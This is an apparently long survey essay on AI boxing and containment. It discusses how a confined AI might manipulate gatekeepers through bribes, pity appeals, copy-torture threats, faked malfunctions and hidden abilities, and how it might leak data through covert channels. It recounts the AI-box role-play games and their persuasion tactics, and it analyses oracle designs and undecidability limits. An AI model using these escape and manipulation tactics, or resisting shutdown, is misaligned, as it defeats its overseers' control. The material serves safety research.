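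This reassures only a team that severely limits its AI's data. titotal concedes that no real AI would be anywhere near as constrained as the imagined one. For example, an AI trained on human writing can learn about grief from what people have written, without having to deduce that people grieve.

### A message from the stars

A mind that can learn enough about people still has to find something that will move them. In *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) consider what would happen if the first superior mind to address humanity came from space. They argue that nobody could be certain of making a complex alien message safe.

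People could print a simple picture or plain text and study it on paper, where only its meaning could do harm. A long technical message would need a computer, and if the senders had compressed it, reading it would mean running their instructions. Hippke and Learned imagine a message containing an AI that offers to learn our language and answer questions. A cautious government runs it on a computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs in place to end the experiment at any time.

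The AI offers a cure for cancer in exchange for 10% more computing power. Accepting seems rational, but it starts the government trading with the AI, with no obvious place to stop. One night the AI offers to cure a guard's dying daughter in return for something small. It may also complain of incredible pain from small faults in its box. Whistle-blowers tell the public, a cult forms, and perhaps a majority of voters come to want the AI released.

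These scenes are plausible, but the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI *will* persuade or trick its keepers comes from earlier writing about boxed AI, which the paper cites without adding evidence. Hippke and Learned also argue that if the AI has any chance of escaping in each period, it will eventually get out. That is true if the chance stays the same and the experiment never ends. With a constant yearly chance *p*, the chance of escape within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% a year, this is about 10% after ten years, 63% after a century and 99% after 460 years. But if the guards learn from each attempt and halve that risk every year, the total never rises above about 2%, and they could also end the experiment with the bombs.

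The word "impossible" in the paper's title therefore means only that some risk would remain. Hippke and Learned believe that the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read any message that arrives.

### Offers, pleas and arguments

Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists several things a boxed AI might try. It could offer enormous wealth and power to whoever releases it, say that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases, or claim that only it can prevent a threat to humanity's survival. It could also predict a disaster that then happens. A correct prediction would impress the gatekeeper more than a promise, because she could check it. But it should also alarm her. A sealed AI, like a doctor sealed in a town, would know nothing about the outside world's earthquakes or power stations, so information she thought she had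 kept out must have got in.

She has a fairly good defence against offers. She can ask for the cure first, have other people test it and keep the door shut. This works less well if the cure is something nobody understands, such as the blueprints for tiny robots that Hippke and Learned imagine, because testing it would mean building it.

An appeal to pity requires no personal knowledge of the gatekeeper and gives her nothing to test. She only has to believe that the doctor can suffer. A moral argument goes further by challenging her reasons for keeping the door shut. If she thinks it is right to do so, the doctor can argue that it is wrong to imprison a mind that has harmed nobody. She could answer that a superintelligence might construct an argument she cannot fault for either side of any question, so her failure to find a flaw is little evidence that the argument is sound. Rejecting such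 arguments is a reasonable policy, but it would also make her reject a sound one.

An AI can influence its observers even if they refuse to listen to it. Bostrom imagines an AI that fakes whatever malfunction is most likely to make its engineers, who think they are fixing a fault, restart it or build a successor with similar goals.

### A threat made of copies

*The AI in a box boxes you* (2010), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a threat meant to work on a gatekeeper who is determined not to release the AI. The AI tells her that unless she releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of her and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It will put every copy in exactly the situation she was in five minutes ago, and will torture a copy only if that copy refuses to release the AI. Then it asks how certain she is that she is outside the box.

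If a million copies have the same experiences as the original, she cannot tell whether she is the original or a copy. If she treats each possibility as equally likely, she has a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of being the original. The philosopher Adam Elga had defended this way of counting in a paper about Dr. Evil, who learns that someone has duplicated him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, though he was not entirely comfortable with this.

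The gatekeeper has good reasons to doubt that the AI can carry out its threat. A text conversation does not contain enough information to reconstruct her brain, and simulating millions of people for a thousand years each would take far more computing power than a sensible team would provide. However, a simulated copy of her could not inspect the real computer to confirm these limits.

The standard answer is about the AI's motive. An AI that can copy her can also predict her. If it predicts that she will refuse and switch it off, the threat would gain it nothing, so it has no reason to make one. Suppose that release is worth *B* to the AI, that being switched off would cost it *C*, and that she gives in with probability *q*. Making the threat pays only if

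*qB* > (1 − *q*)*C*, or equivalently *q* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If release is worth 99 times what the AI stands to lose, the threat is worth making once *q*, the chance that the gatekeeper gives in, exceeds 1%. A gatekeeper who would *probably* refuse is therefore not safe. She has to be almost certain to refuse, and the AI has to know it. An inward leak that reveals her policy protects her, because an AI that knew nothing of it might try the threat anyway.

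The AI could respond by committing itself to punish every refusal, whatever the gatekeeper's policy is, and the outcome might then depend on who made a credible commitment first. Threats are also hard to tell from offers. Suppose the AI is already running a million suffering minds and offers to stop in return for its freedom. That is a threat if it started them in order to bargain, and an offer if it would have run them anyway, but the gatekeeper cannot see which. The observers would still learn from the threat some of what they built the town to find out, since a doctor that threatens torture is plainly unsafe to release.

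### Anthropic capture

An AI's doubt about whether it is simulated could also restrain it. Bostrom calls this "anthropic capture". *Superintelligence 13* explains that an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways the simulators would reward.

Bostrom thinks the effect would depend on what the AI wants. Suppose it believes with probability *s* that it is simulated. Cooperating earns it a reward worth *S* if it is simulated, and escaping gains it *R* if it is not. Leaving other payoffs aside, it should cooperate when *sS* > (1 − *s*)*R*. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might expect a million as a reward in a simulation and 10²⁰ from conquering the real world. Even if it is 99.9% sure that it is simulated, it does better by trying to escape. An AI that would be fully satisfied with forty-five paperclips values both outcomes equally, so it cooperates whenever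 it thinks it is probably simulated.

The doctor in the town really is in a simulation, and its makers plan to reward good behaviour. It might stay restrained after release if it suspected that the office was another layer of simulation. But the same suspicion makes the safety test unreliable, because the observers see only how the doctor behaves when it thinks someone may be judging it. Testers have since measured this kind of suspicion in real models.

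*Message to Any Future AI* tries to encourage the suspicion by telling any AI reader that it is probably inside a simulation with an unknown number of levels, whose makers are testing its benevolence towards humans. This is a deliberate inward leak. But the AI can adopt the gatekeeper's policy of ignoring threats of punishment, so that nobody has a reason to make them. A promised reward would be harder to dismiss on those grounds, but the AI would still have to believe that someone would deliver it.

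### From possible to likely

One coherent story is enough to challenge a claim that something is impossible. Someone who thinks that no mind could learn about its keepers from very little data, or that words could never persuade a resolute person, has to explain what is wrong with these stories. But the stories do not show how likely such an escape is, because they give no evidence about the chance of success at each step. Suppose the doctor has to suspect that it has observers, learn about them, find an appeal that would work, deliver it and overcome the gatekeeper's resolve. If each step has an 80% chance of success given the ones before, the plan works about a third of the time. At 50% each, it works about 3% of the time.

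In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares people who warn about superintelligence, Bostrom above all, with religious thinkers who hold that human minds are too limited to judge what reasons God might have for permitting evil. The comparison also applies to arguments about persuasion. If a gatekeeper says she cannot imagine any message that would change her mind, the usual answer is that a superintelligence could. That may be true, but people could give the same answer even if no such message existed, so the answer is not evidence that one does.

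The writers of these stories also control both sides of the conversation. Yudkowsky wrote his senders so that they never suspect anything, but a real gatekeeper might become suspicious.

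## Mathematical limits on containment and designs that ignore human reactions

Computer scientists measure how much an AI could learn or communicate through a given gap in its containment in bits, as they do with leaks from ordinary programs. The stories about sealed minds don't quantify either amount.

### Leaks that nobody intended

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes several ways a borrowed program could pass data to its owner. The program could use the customer's bill, which Lampson called a legitimate channel because the bill has to reach the owner anyway. It could also leave data in storage that the owner later reads, or use a covert channel, which in Lampson's stricter sense is one not meant to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

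Total isolation, in which a confined program never calls another program, would stop these leaks. Lampson thought it impractical because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed that the customer should determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and that the operating system should enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. He thought this was possible but might take a lot of computing resources. A customer who can accept some leakage can instead limit how much information each channel carries. For example, a suitably restricted bill leaks only a few bits or tens of bits.

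Reducing a leak from a few bits to none is much harder. Given enough time, a program can reliably send a message through any effect it has on the rest of the system, however faint. Lampson also doubted that there is any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so nobody can be sure that every channel is closed.

Covert channels matter less for the simulated town than this suggests. The owner of Lampson's program knows where to look for the hidden signal and how to decode it. The gatekeeper isn't trying to decode anything, so she would learn nothing if the doctor made the computer run slightly slower. The doctor might reach another AI or a sympathiser that way, but to persuade the gatekeeper it needs a message that she notices and understands.

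Lampson's most basic requirement is more useful here. A confined program must be memoryless, meaning it keeps nothing from one use to the next. In the example of the 64 appeals, the doctor could repeatedly halve its list only because it remembered the earlier reactions. If the team restored it to the same state every morning, the doctor would start each day with all 64 appeals and could never collect more than a day's worth of reactions. But the team would learn nothing about how the doctor changes over months, and the gatekeeper would still remember everything she had seen.

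### What a few bits can carry

An answer of *k* bits can be any one of 2^*k* possible messages. English text carries roughly one bit per character, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. A page of 3,000 characters therefore carries about 3,000 bits.

| Channel | Bits | Possible messages | Time to read them all at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 2 | 2 minutes |
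| One choice from a prepared list | 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| A yes-or-no answer every day for a year | 365 | about 10¹¹⁰ | far longer than the age of the universe |
| A page of text | about 3,000 | about 10⁹⁰³ | far longer than the age of the universe |

A 10-bit channel is safer than a page of text mainly because the team can read every possible message before the AI chooses one. Three people could read all 1,024 messages in a day and agree that none is a reason to release the AI. A 20-bit channel allows over a million messages, which would take one person two years of nonstop reading.

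A year of daily yes-or-no answers contains as much information as a paragraph of about sixty words, which is long enough for a moving appeal. Nobody would read the answers as letters, but they have influence when people act on them. Suppose the team asks the doctor twenty such questions about how to rewrite a hospital's software and follows every answer. The doctor has then chosen one of about a million versions of the software without saying anything that could count as persuasion.

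Narrow channels make an AI much less useful. The genetic text of an RNA vaccine is about 4,000 letters long, and each letter is one of four, so writing it down takes about 8,000 bits. At one yes-or-no answer a day, the doctor would need about 22 years to dictate it. If the team already had 1,024 candidate vaccines, the doctor could pick the best with a single 10-bit answer. A narrow channel therefore works well for choosing among ideas people already have, but poorly for getting new ones.

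It is even less suited to watching the town. A modest video feed of a million bits a second delivers about 86 billion bits a day. A team that cut this to 10 bits would have an oracle but could no longer observe the town, which was the reason for building it. Slowing the AI's output is a milder way to narrow a channel, and researchers have since measured how this affects the AI's persuasiveness.

### How much to let through

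In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous. It could make offers and threats or, without ever mentioning release, give answers that subtly change the world until someone has a reason to release it.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) proposed narrowing the channel as the AI becomes more capable. Past some level of intelligence, people should not hold two-way conversations with an AI they don't trust. Past a higher level, they should take great care even with log files, the records a program keeps of its own operation. The evidence for the first limit comes mainly from Yudkowsky's role-playing games and other people's repetitions of them. The second limit is an extrapolation, based on the idea that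 a programmer who reads a log is also an observer.

The rule does not specify where the levels are, and a team would have difficulty finding them. The team would have to test the AI to learn how capable it is, but Babcock and colleagues point out that the tests needed to show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. A cautious team could start with the narrowest channel and widen it gradually. That helps only if the AI's performance through a narrow channel reliably indicates what it could do through a wider one, and an AI trying to get a wider channel might hide its abilities.

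Babcock and colleagues also sort precautions by how much they burden developers. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, medium containment involves noticeable compromises, and heavy containment severely limits what developers can do. They class limiting an AI to multiple-choice answers as heavy. In a follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy expect that developers in a competitive race would not accept heavy measures, because anyone who did would fall behind. They describe containment as a tool for testing an AI while people develop better safeguards, not as a long-term solution.

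The follow-up treats the inward leak as something developers can control. In ordinary computer security, keeping a system's design secret is a weak defence because attackers can study the system from outside. But the makers of a boxed AI choose everything it learns from, so they have a better chance of keeping secrets. They could withhold books on psychology and salesmanship, or stop the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, much like Lampson's memoryless program.

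But withholding information about people conflicts with another safety method, value learning, in which an AI learns what people want so that it can help them get it. An AI that knows what people want also knows what would persuade them. Babcock and colleagues hoped that some set of facts about human preferences might allow value learning without enabling manipulation, but they did not identify one.

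### Oracles with a short list of answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) instead arrange the AI's reward so that it gains nothing by manipulating people. They deliberately assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one thing it could say would lead to its release, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. If such an oracle could choose its words freely, it would say whatever led to its release.

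A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its makers have checked. For this to be safe, its reward must depend only on the current question. An oracle that answered one question a day and cared about its total reward over a year might use its 365 answers as parts of one plan, even if each answer were harmless alone. If each answer is a separate episode with its own reward, the oracle has no reason to give a worse answer today to set up an escape next month.

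Using several oracles can bring the problem back. Suppose a team is confident that any 5-bit message is safe but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. It could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This causes no trouble if the team can check and reward the first half before it asks for the second. If it can check only the complete answer, two halves that are safe separately might form a dangerous 10-bit message. Even without communicating, each oracle might supply its half and expect the other to supply the rest, because both would benefit from the release.

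People act on a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so the oracle can make its own predictions come true. If it names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. For questions that are hard to score, such as which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

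The last method lets people judge what is "better" by intuition, so the oracle scores well by predicting what will impress them. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the method works if the oracle knows enough about people and their future reactions. The short list limits how much information gets out, but the scoring rewards the oracle for knowing how people react, which would also help it persuade them.

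### The counterfactual oracle

Their other design removes human reactions from the reward. The makers ask the oracle to predict some measurable quantity *F*, such as the number of flu cases next month. A random device then decides whether people will read the answer *o*. With a small probability *p*, nobody ever reads it, and an automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and scores the prediction. Otherwise the oracle receives a fixed reward *c*, which Armstrong and O'Rourke set to zero, and shuts down before people read the answer.

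If *S*(*F*, *o*) is the score for answering *o* when the truth is *F*, the oracle's expected reward is

*E*[*R*] = *p* × *E*[*S*(*F*, *o*) | unread] + (1 − *p*) × *c*.

The answer *o* does not appear in the second term, so the oracle gets the same *c* however people would react, even if they would open the box. It also gets *c* before they react. In the first term nobody sees the answer, so *F* cannot depend on it. The oracle can improve its reward only by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its prediction.

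A common score is minus the squared error, *S* = −(*F* − *o*)². If *m* is the average value of *F* when the answer goes unread, the expected score is −(*m* − *o*)² minus the variance of *F*, which the oracle cannot affect. So the best answer is *o* = *m*, for any *c* and any *p* above zero. More generally, the design needs a "proper" scoring rule, one that gives the highest expected score to an honest statement of the average.

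Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the effect with an imaginary company whose profit depends partly on what the oracle predicts. If nobody reads the prediction, the profit is 6. If people read it, the profit is 70% of 6 plus 60% of the prediction. The table compares an ordinary oracle, whose answers people always read before it is scored, with a counterfactual oracle for which *p* is 1% and *c* is zero.

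| Prediction | Profit if people read it | Ordinary oracle's score | Profit if nobody reads it | Counterfactual oracle's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | −3.24 | 6 | 0 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | −1.17 | 6 | −0.03 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 6 | −0.20 |

The ordinary oracle gets a perfect score by predicting 10.5, because making that prediction causes it to come true. The counterfactual oracle does best by predicting 6. People who read this prediction will see a profit of 7.8 and may think the oracle made a mistake, but it correctly predicted what the profit would have been without its prediction.

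Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to make such predictions for 26 fictional companies. It learned only from the unread answers. As the calculation would suggest, its error fell to zero on those answers but not on the ones that people "read". The experiment confirms that the reward produces the intended forecasts. It is weak evidence about persuasion, since the network could output only a number and had no way to learn about readers.

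The design also prevents part of the inward leak. A counterfactual oracle learns only from occasions when nobody read its answer, so it never receives a reaction to anything it wrote, unlike the doctor who read the team's reactions in the weather. This meets the rule in Wood's account of Chalmers's talk without requiring people to hide their faces or decisions.

### What the design cannot do

The counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that an automatic system can check later. Asking whether a new drug works is useful only if someone will test the drug even when the answer goes unread. People could not ask for a good moral argument or a promising theory, because no instrument measures those. The team also cannot ask a second oracle the same question after losing the first answer, because the first oracle might predict this and would then base its answer on a world in which people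 read the second oracle's answer.

A true answer can still do harm. If the oracle correctly predicts that a bank will fail, people who read the prediction may rush to withdraw their money and make the failure worse, even though the oracle did not choose its answer to cause a panic. The score also restrains only the part of the answer that the automatic system scores. If the oracle added a page of explanation to its number, the formula would neither reward nor penalize it for manipulating readers in that explanation.

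This design depends on the AI having no goal other than this reward. In the example, a misleading prediction of 10.5 lowers the oracle's expected reward by only 0.20, because the system scores just one answer in a hundred. If the oracle had acquired another goal, and the chance of release was worth more to it than 0.20, it would do better to write an appeal that someone might read. Raising *p* increases the expected penalty but also discards more answers. The oracle must also be unable to influence the random device or the automatic scorer.

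*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant of the oracle that avoids throwing answers away. Answers go unread only in the model that the AI uses for planning, so people can read every answer it actually gives. This makes the oracle more useful, but its makers must then be sure that the AI really plans with the model they gave it.

### An operator locked in with the AI

Predictions are a small part of what people want from an AI. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a "boxed myopic agent" for any task that a person can judge, including writing arguments and proposing research. "Myopic" means that the agent optimizes only for the reward in the current episode.

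The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives each of its outputs a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets zero reward for every remaining step.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps. An AI that persuades the operator to open the door after step 40 can earn at most 40, whereas one that keeps working may earn up to 100. Its score is final before the operator can do anything for it in the outside world, so it has nothing to gain from taking over that world, even if it knows all about it and sees exactly how to do so. Unlike Chalmers's sealed simulation, the design does not depend on keeping the AI ignorant, and Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced AI to work out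 that an outside world exists.

The AI might believe that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, not the number the operator gave. It could then hope to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit all the AI's experience equally well.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI favor models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs *ℓ* units of memory starts with a weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is a number between 0 and 1. At *β* = 0.5, ten extra units reduce a model's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. A model in which the outside world affects the reward during an episode must track both that world and the room, so it should need more memory and start with a lower weight than a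 model that tracks only the room.

They call a model "benign" if the rewards it predicts in an episode do not depend on outside events that the AI's actions in that episode caused. Their safety theorem states that

lim(*β* → 0) *P*(from some episode onwards, the AI always plans with a benign model) = 1.

If the makers penalise memory heavily enough, they can bring the probability as close to 1 as they like that the AI eventually loses all interest in influencing the outside world. A companion theorem shows that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions during training.

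The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the true description of the world is among the models the AI considers. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. The proof depends most on this last assumption. Cohen and colleagues support it by reporting that, among programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This is at best indirect evidence, as they acknowledge by calling it a proof of concept.

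The theorem does not establish when the AI becomes safe, and an escape in an early episode would be enough to cause a disaster. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. That seems reasonable for an AI that starts with no knowledge, but it would not apply to one that had read a great deal of human writing before entering the room. The algorithm also needs far more computation than any real computer could provide, since it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

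This design still depends on human reactions, because the operator's reaction inside the room is the AI's reward. The AI therefore has a strong incentive to learn what impresses the operator. It will try to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high score. Cohen and colleagues answer that it could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That works when the operator believes the threat, but an operator who leaves with a bad plan and thinks it is good will not know to do nothing.

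### Whether a program can recognise harm in advance

Instead of relying on rewards, a team might have a computer check each action the AI proposes and block anything harmful. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that no such checker can work in general. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

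In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that applies the predictor to its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the predictor cannot exist.

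Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm.

1. Suppose that a checker can always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and build a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful.
3. Running *T* harms nobody by itself, so the new program does harm exactly when *T* stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops.
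5. No program can reveal this for every *T* and *I*, so the checker cannot exist.

To apply the result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, could contain any program. Containing the machine would then require the impossible checker.

The proof is valid, but it uses a very demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Keeping a computer switched off prevents harm but fails this definition because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem rules out a checker that is always right, but still allows one that sometimes returns "I don't know", combined with a rule that nothing runs without a definite "safe".

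Such a checker is possible because undecidability rules out only a method that works for every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that the halting problem does not prevent an algorithm from answering correctly for *some* programs. For example, a program that only prints one word will certainly stop. Engineers already use mathematical proof to verify restricted kinds of software, such as programs for scheduling trains.

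Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that the restrictions that allow proofs about software would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about usefulness and not part of the theorem. It brings their claim that a superintelligence "cannot be contained" close to Chalmers's remark that a leakproof simulation is impossible or at least pointless.

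One example that Alfonseca and colleagues used in 2016 now weakens their argument. A "busy beaver" is the simple machine that does the most work before stopping, among all machines with a given number of internal states. No general method can find it. They reported that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved, and took this as a sign of how much harder a superintelligence would be to check. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, but people solved this part of it by working through the cases. A modern AI is vastly larger than a five-state machine, so the proof shows that particular cases can be solved, but not that anyone can produce such a proof for an AI.

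### Building from parts that people can check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can verify every possible AI and conclude that people should build AI from parts with proven properties. They note that a standard neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input has *L* bits, someone could in principle check all 2^*L* inputs.

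For a 10-bit input, this means 1,024 checks. For 300 bits, the length of a couple of sentences in a compact code, it means about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each answer as it comes out. A judging program examines the network's output and replaces anything it rejects with a harmless stock reply, so the system never gives an answer that the judge would reject.

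The guarantee weakens when developers put the network in a loop, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again, as AI agents do. A loop might never end, and a judge that approves each step separately may miss their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the system to stop after a fixed number of steps, which would make the question decidable again but limit the length of the tasks the system can do.

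Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the difficulty remains even when the system is finite. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but can take impossibly long, and checking a safety property across all finite systems is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. So no checker can reject every unsafe system, approve every safe one and always finish in a reasonable time.

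A team with a boxed AI can give up the second of these. If it can't prove that a safe AI is safe, it can keep the AI locked up and lose only the benefits of releasing it. Gumbau Mezquita's result is therefore a serious obstacle to certifying every AI, but a smaller one for a team that is willing to keep an AI locked up when it can't prove the AI is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers an AI that rewrites its own program. He proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. He concludes that even if people know an AI is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will be safe after its next change. This does not follow from the theorem. In his own example, the rewrite makes every program unsafe, so the answer is always "no". The undecidable question in that example is whether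 the program was safe before the rewrite.

His conclusion does hold for other rules. For instance, a rewritten program might misbehave only if some calculation described in the old version eventually stops. But a team could refuse any rewrite that comes without a proof, or forbid rewriting while it tests the AI. Gumbau Mezquita treats boxing as this kind of trade-off, giving up some of the AI's generality in return for assurance.

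Persuasion raises a separate problem of definition, which comes before any question of computability. A team can state exactly what it means for a program never to open a network connection, and might then prove that it never will. To prove that the doctor will never persuade the gatekeeper, the team would need an equally exact definition of the messages that would persuade her. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has supplied the judging program, and they call defining it the main practical difficulty. The gatekeeper can judge a list of 1,024 answers herself by reading them all in advance, but for a page of text, somebody would have to write down what counts as manipulation.

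## Games and experiments in which a person decides whether to free or switch off a machine

Since nobody can prove that an AI will never persuade its gatekeeper to release it, people have put volunteers in the gatekeeper's position to see what happens. The best-known examples are the role-playing games that Yudkowsky began in 2002. Psychologists have also studied a smaller decision under controlled conditions by asking people to switch off a robot they had just met.

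### Yudkowsky's games

The games grew out of an argument on a mailing list. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, kept meeting people who wanted to seal an AI in a computer until it convinced them that it was safe. He thought that a mind far beyond theirs would convince them whether or not it was safe. They answered that they could always say no. As Yudkowsky (2002) described in *AI-Box Experiments*, he proposed to settle the argument by playing the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. The doubter would play the gatekeeper and could make any resolutions he liked beforehand. If the gatekeeper did not let the AI out, Yudkowsky would pay him $10.

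Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI in both games. Nathan Russell played against him in March 2002 and let him out. David McFadzean played in July for $20 and also let him out. Yudkowsky told the mailing list that the second game lasted about four hours. A gatekeeper has to listen for only two, so McFadzean could have stopped then and collected his money.

Those two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, but Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards. The AI player may lie and manipulate but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. A single gatekeeper makes the decision and may not consult friends. The gatekeeper must keep talking but can resist in any way, including by being illogical or dropping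 out of character. The players may reveal only the result unless both agree to reveal more.

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he expected that anyone who read one would decide that those particular words would not have worked on them. He wanted to refute people who said they could not imagine anything that would persuade them, and a single win against such a person does show that being unable to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence of safety. Hal Finney, another member of the list, wondered how committed the two gatekeepers had been. Yudkowsky liked his suggestion that other people question a gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see what the gatekeeper believed and why.

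Yudkowsky reported three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People had started offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He checked that they could afford to lose, won the first game and lost the next two. Then he stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. These gatekeepers seemed to him merely curious, whereas those in his two earlier games had sincerely doubted that any AI could persuade them. He has said little about his method except that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

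Yudkowsky won his release in three of five games, a remarkable record, but he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Some accounts omit this caution. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* states that he was "often" able to win his release using only persuasive arguments, which is a generous description of three wins by one player. Nobody outside the games can know what he used to win.

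### Other players

The most detailed accounts by another player come from a member of the same online community who writes as Tuxedage. He lost as the AI in January 2013. In September he won once as gatekeeper, by persuading the AI player to give up and stay in the box, and once as the AI. He explained in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that he had tightened the rules for the second game, so that his gatekeeper had to consider what the AI wrote and could not browse the web at the same time.

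Tuxedage's opponent in that game, SoundLogic, had won every previous game as a gatekeeper and stood to lose $40. Tuxedage researched SoundLogic's personality and moral views, then wrote a script of 30 to 40 possible attacks, including logical arguments, pleading and emotional blackmail, though he expected to have time for seven or eight. He delivered them quickly so that SoundLogic could not think carefully about each one, and SoundLogic gave in before Tuxedage had used the attacks he was saving for last.

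When a reader later asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision, he said that after a fair bit of thought he did not, and that the game had perhaps put him into a phase of wanting to let the AI out. If so, a compulsory delay between the decision and the release might have kept the AI in. Yudkowsky's rules exclude this defence, because when a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can immediately say that the week has passed.

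Tuxedage then lost two games in which the gatekeeper would have owed $750 for releasing him. One gatekeeper, Alexei, had insisted on deciding what was true in the fictional world. If the AI argued that 150,000 people would die for every day it stayed locked up, Alexei could answer that nobody dies in this world. Tuxedage refused to blame the rule change and thought his worst mistake was misreading Alexei's personality. The other gatekeeper, who was anonymous, had studied Tuxedage's posts and deceived him about which attacks were working. This gatekeeper held out for five hours, but thought there was a large chance he would have given in if he hadn't read the posts. Tuxedage later beat another anonymous gatekeeper, bringing his record as the AI to two wins and three losses.

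The anonymous gatekeeper's experience is a reason to publish transcripts, since gatekeepers can learn to recognise an attack. pinkgothic (2015), who played the AI, published most of a winning game in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*. The gatekeeper was Tarwedge, a friend and regular role-playing partner who put the AI's chance of winning at 0%.

The AI complained that confinement was like sensory deprivation and would gradually make it useless. It then realised that its makers could deal with this by restoring it from a backup, and that they might already have done so many times. It begged Tarwedge to tell it that it was the first copy. Tarwedge, who had not looked at the clock, released it after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes past the agreed finish.

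pinkgothic had prepared some personal facts about Tarwedge but did not use them. The appeal would work on anyone who believes that the AI can suffer, so this win required much less of an inward leak than Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic. It did not happen between strangers, however. pinkgothic knew Tarwedge to be compassionate and drew on the trust between them. A third person who read the log also thought that the opening scenario, in which competent engineers had built the AI, might have helped it a little. The players had to reconstruct part of the log from memory after Tarwedge's computer restarted.

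*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a more recent loss. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to a human of roughly equal ability, but released Ra, a housemate playing the AI, after they had exchanged messages from separate rooms for about four hours. The two players staked no money, did not announce the game publicly beforehand and kept the conversation secret.

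### Counting the games

These accounts cover thirteen games.

| AI player | When | Games | Gatekeeper released the AI | Gatekeeper refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2002–2008 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Tuxedage | 2013 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
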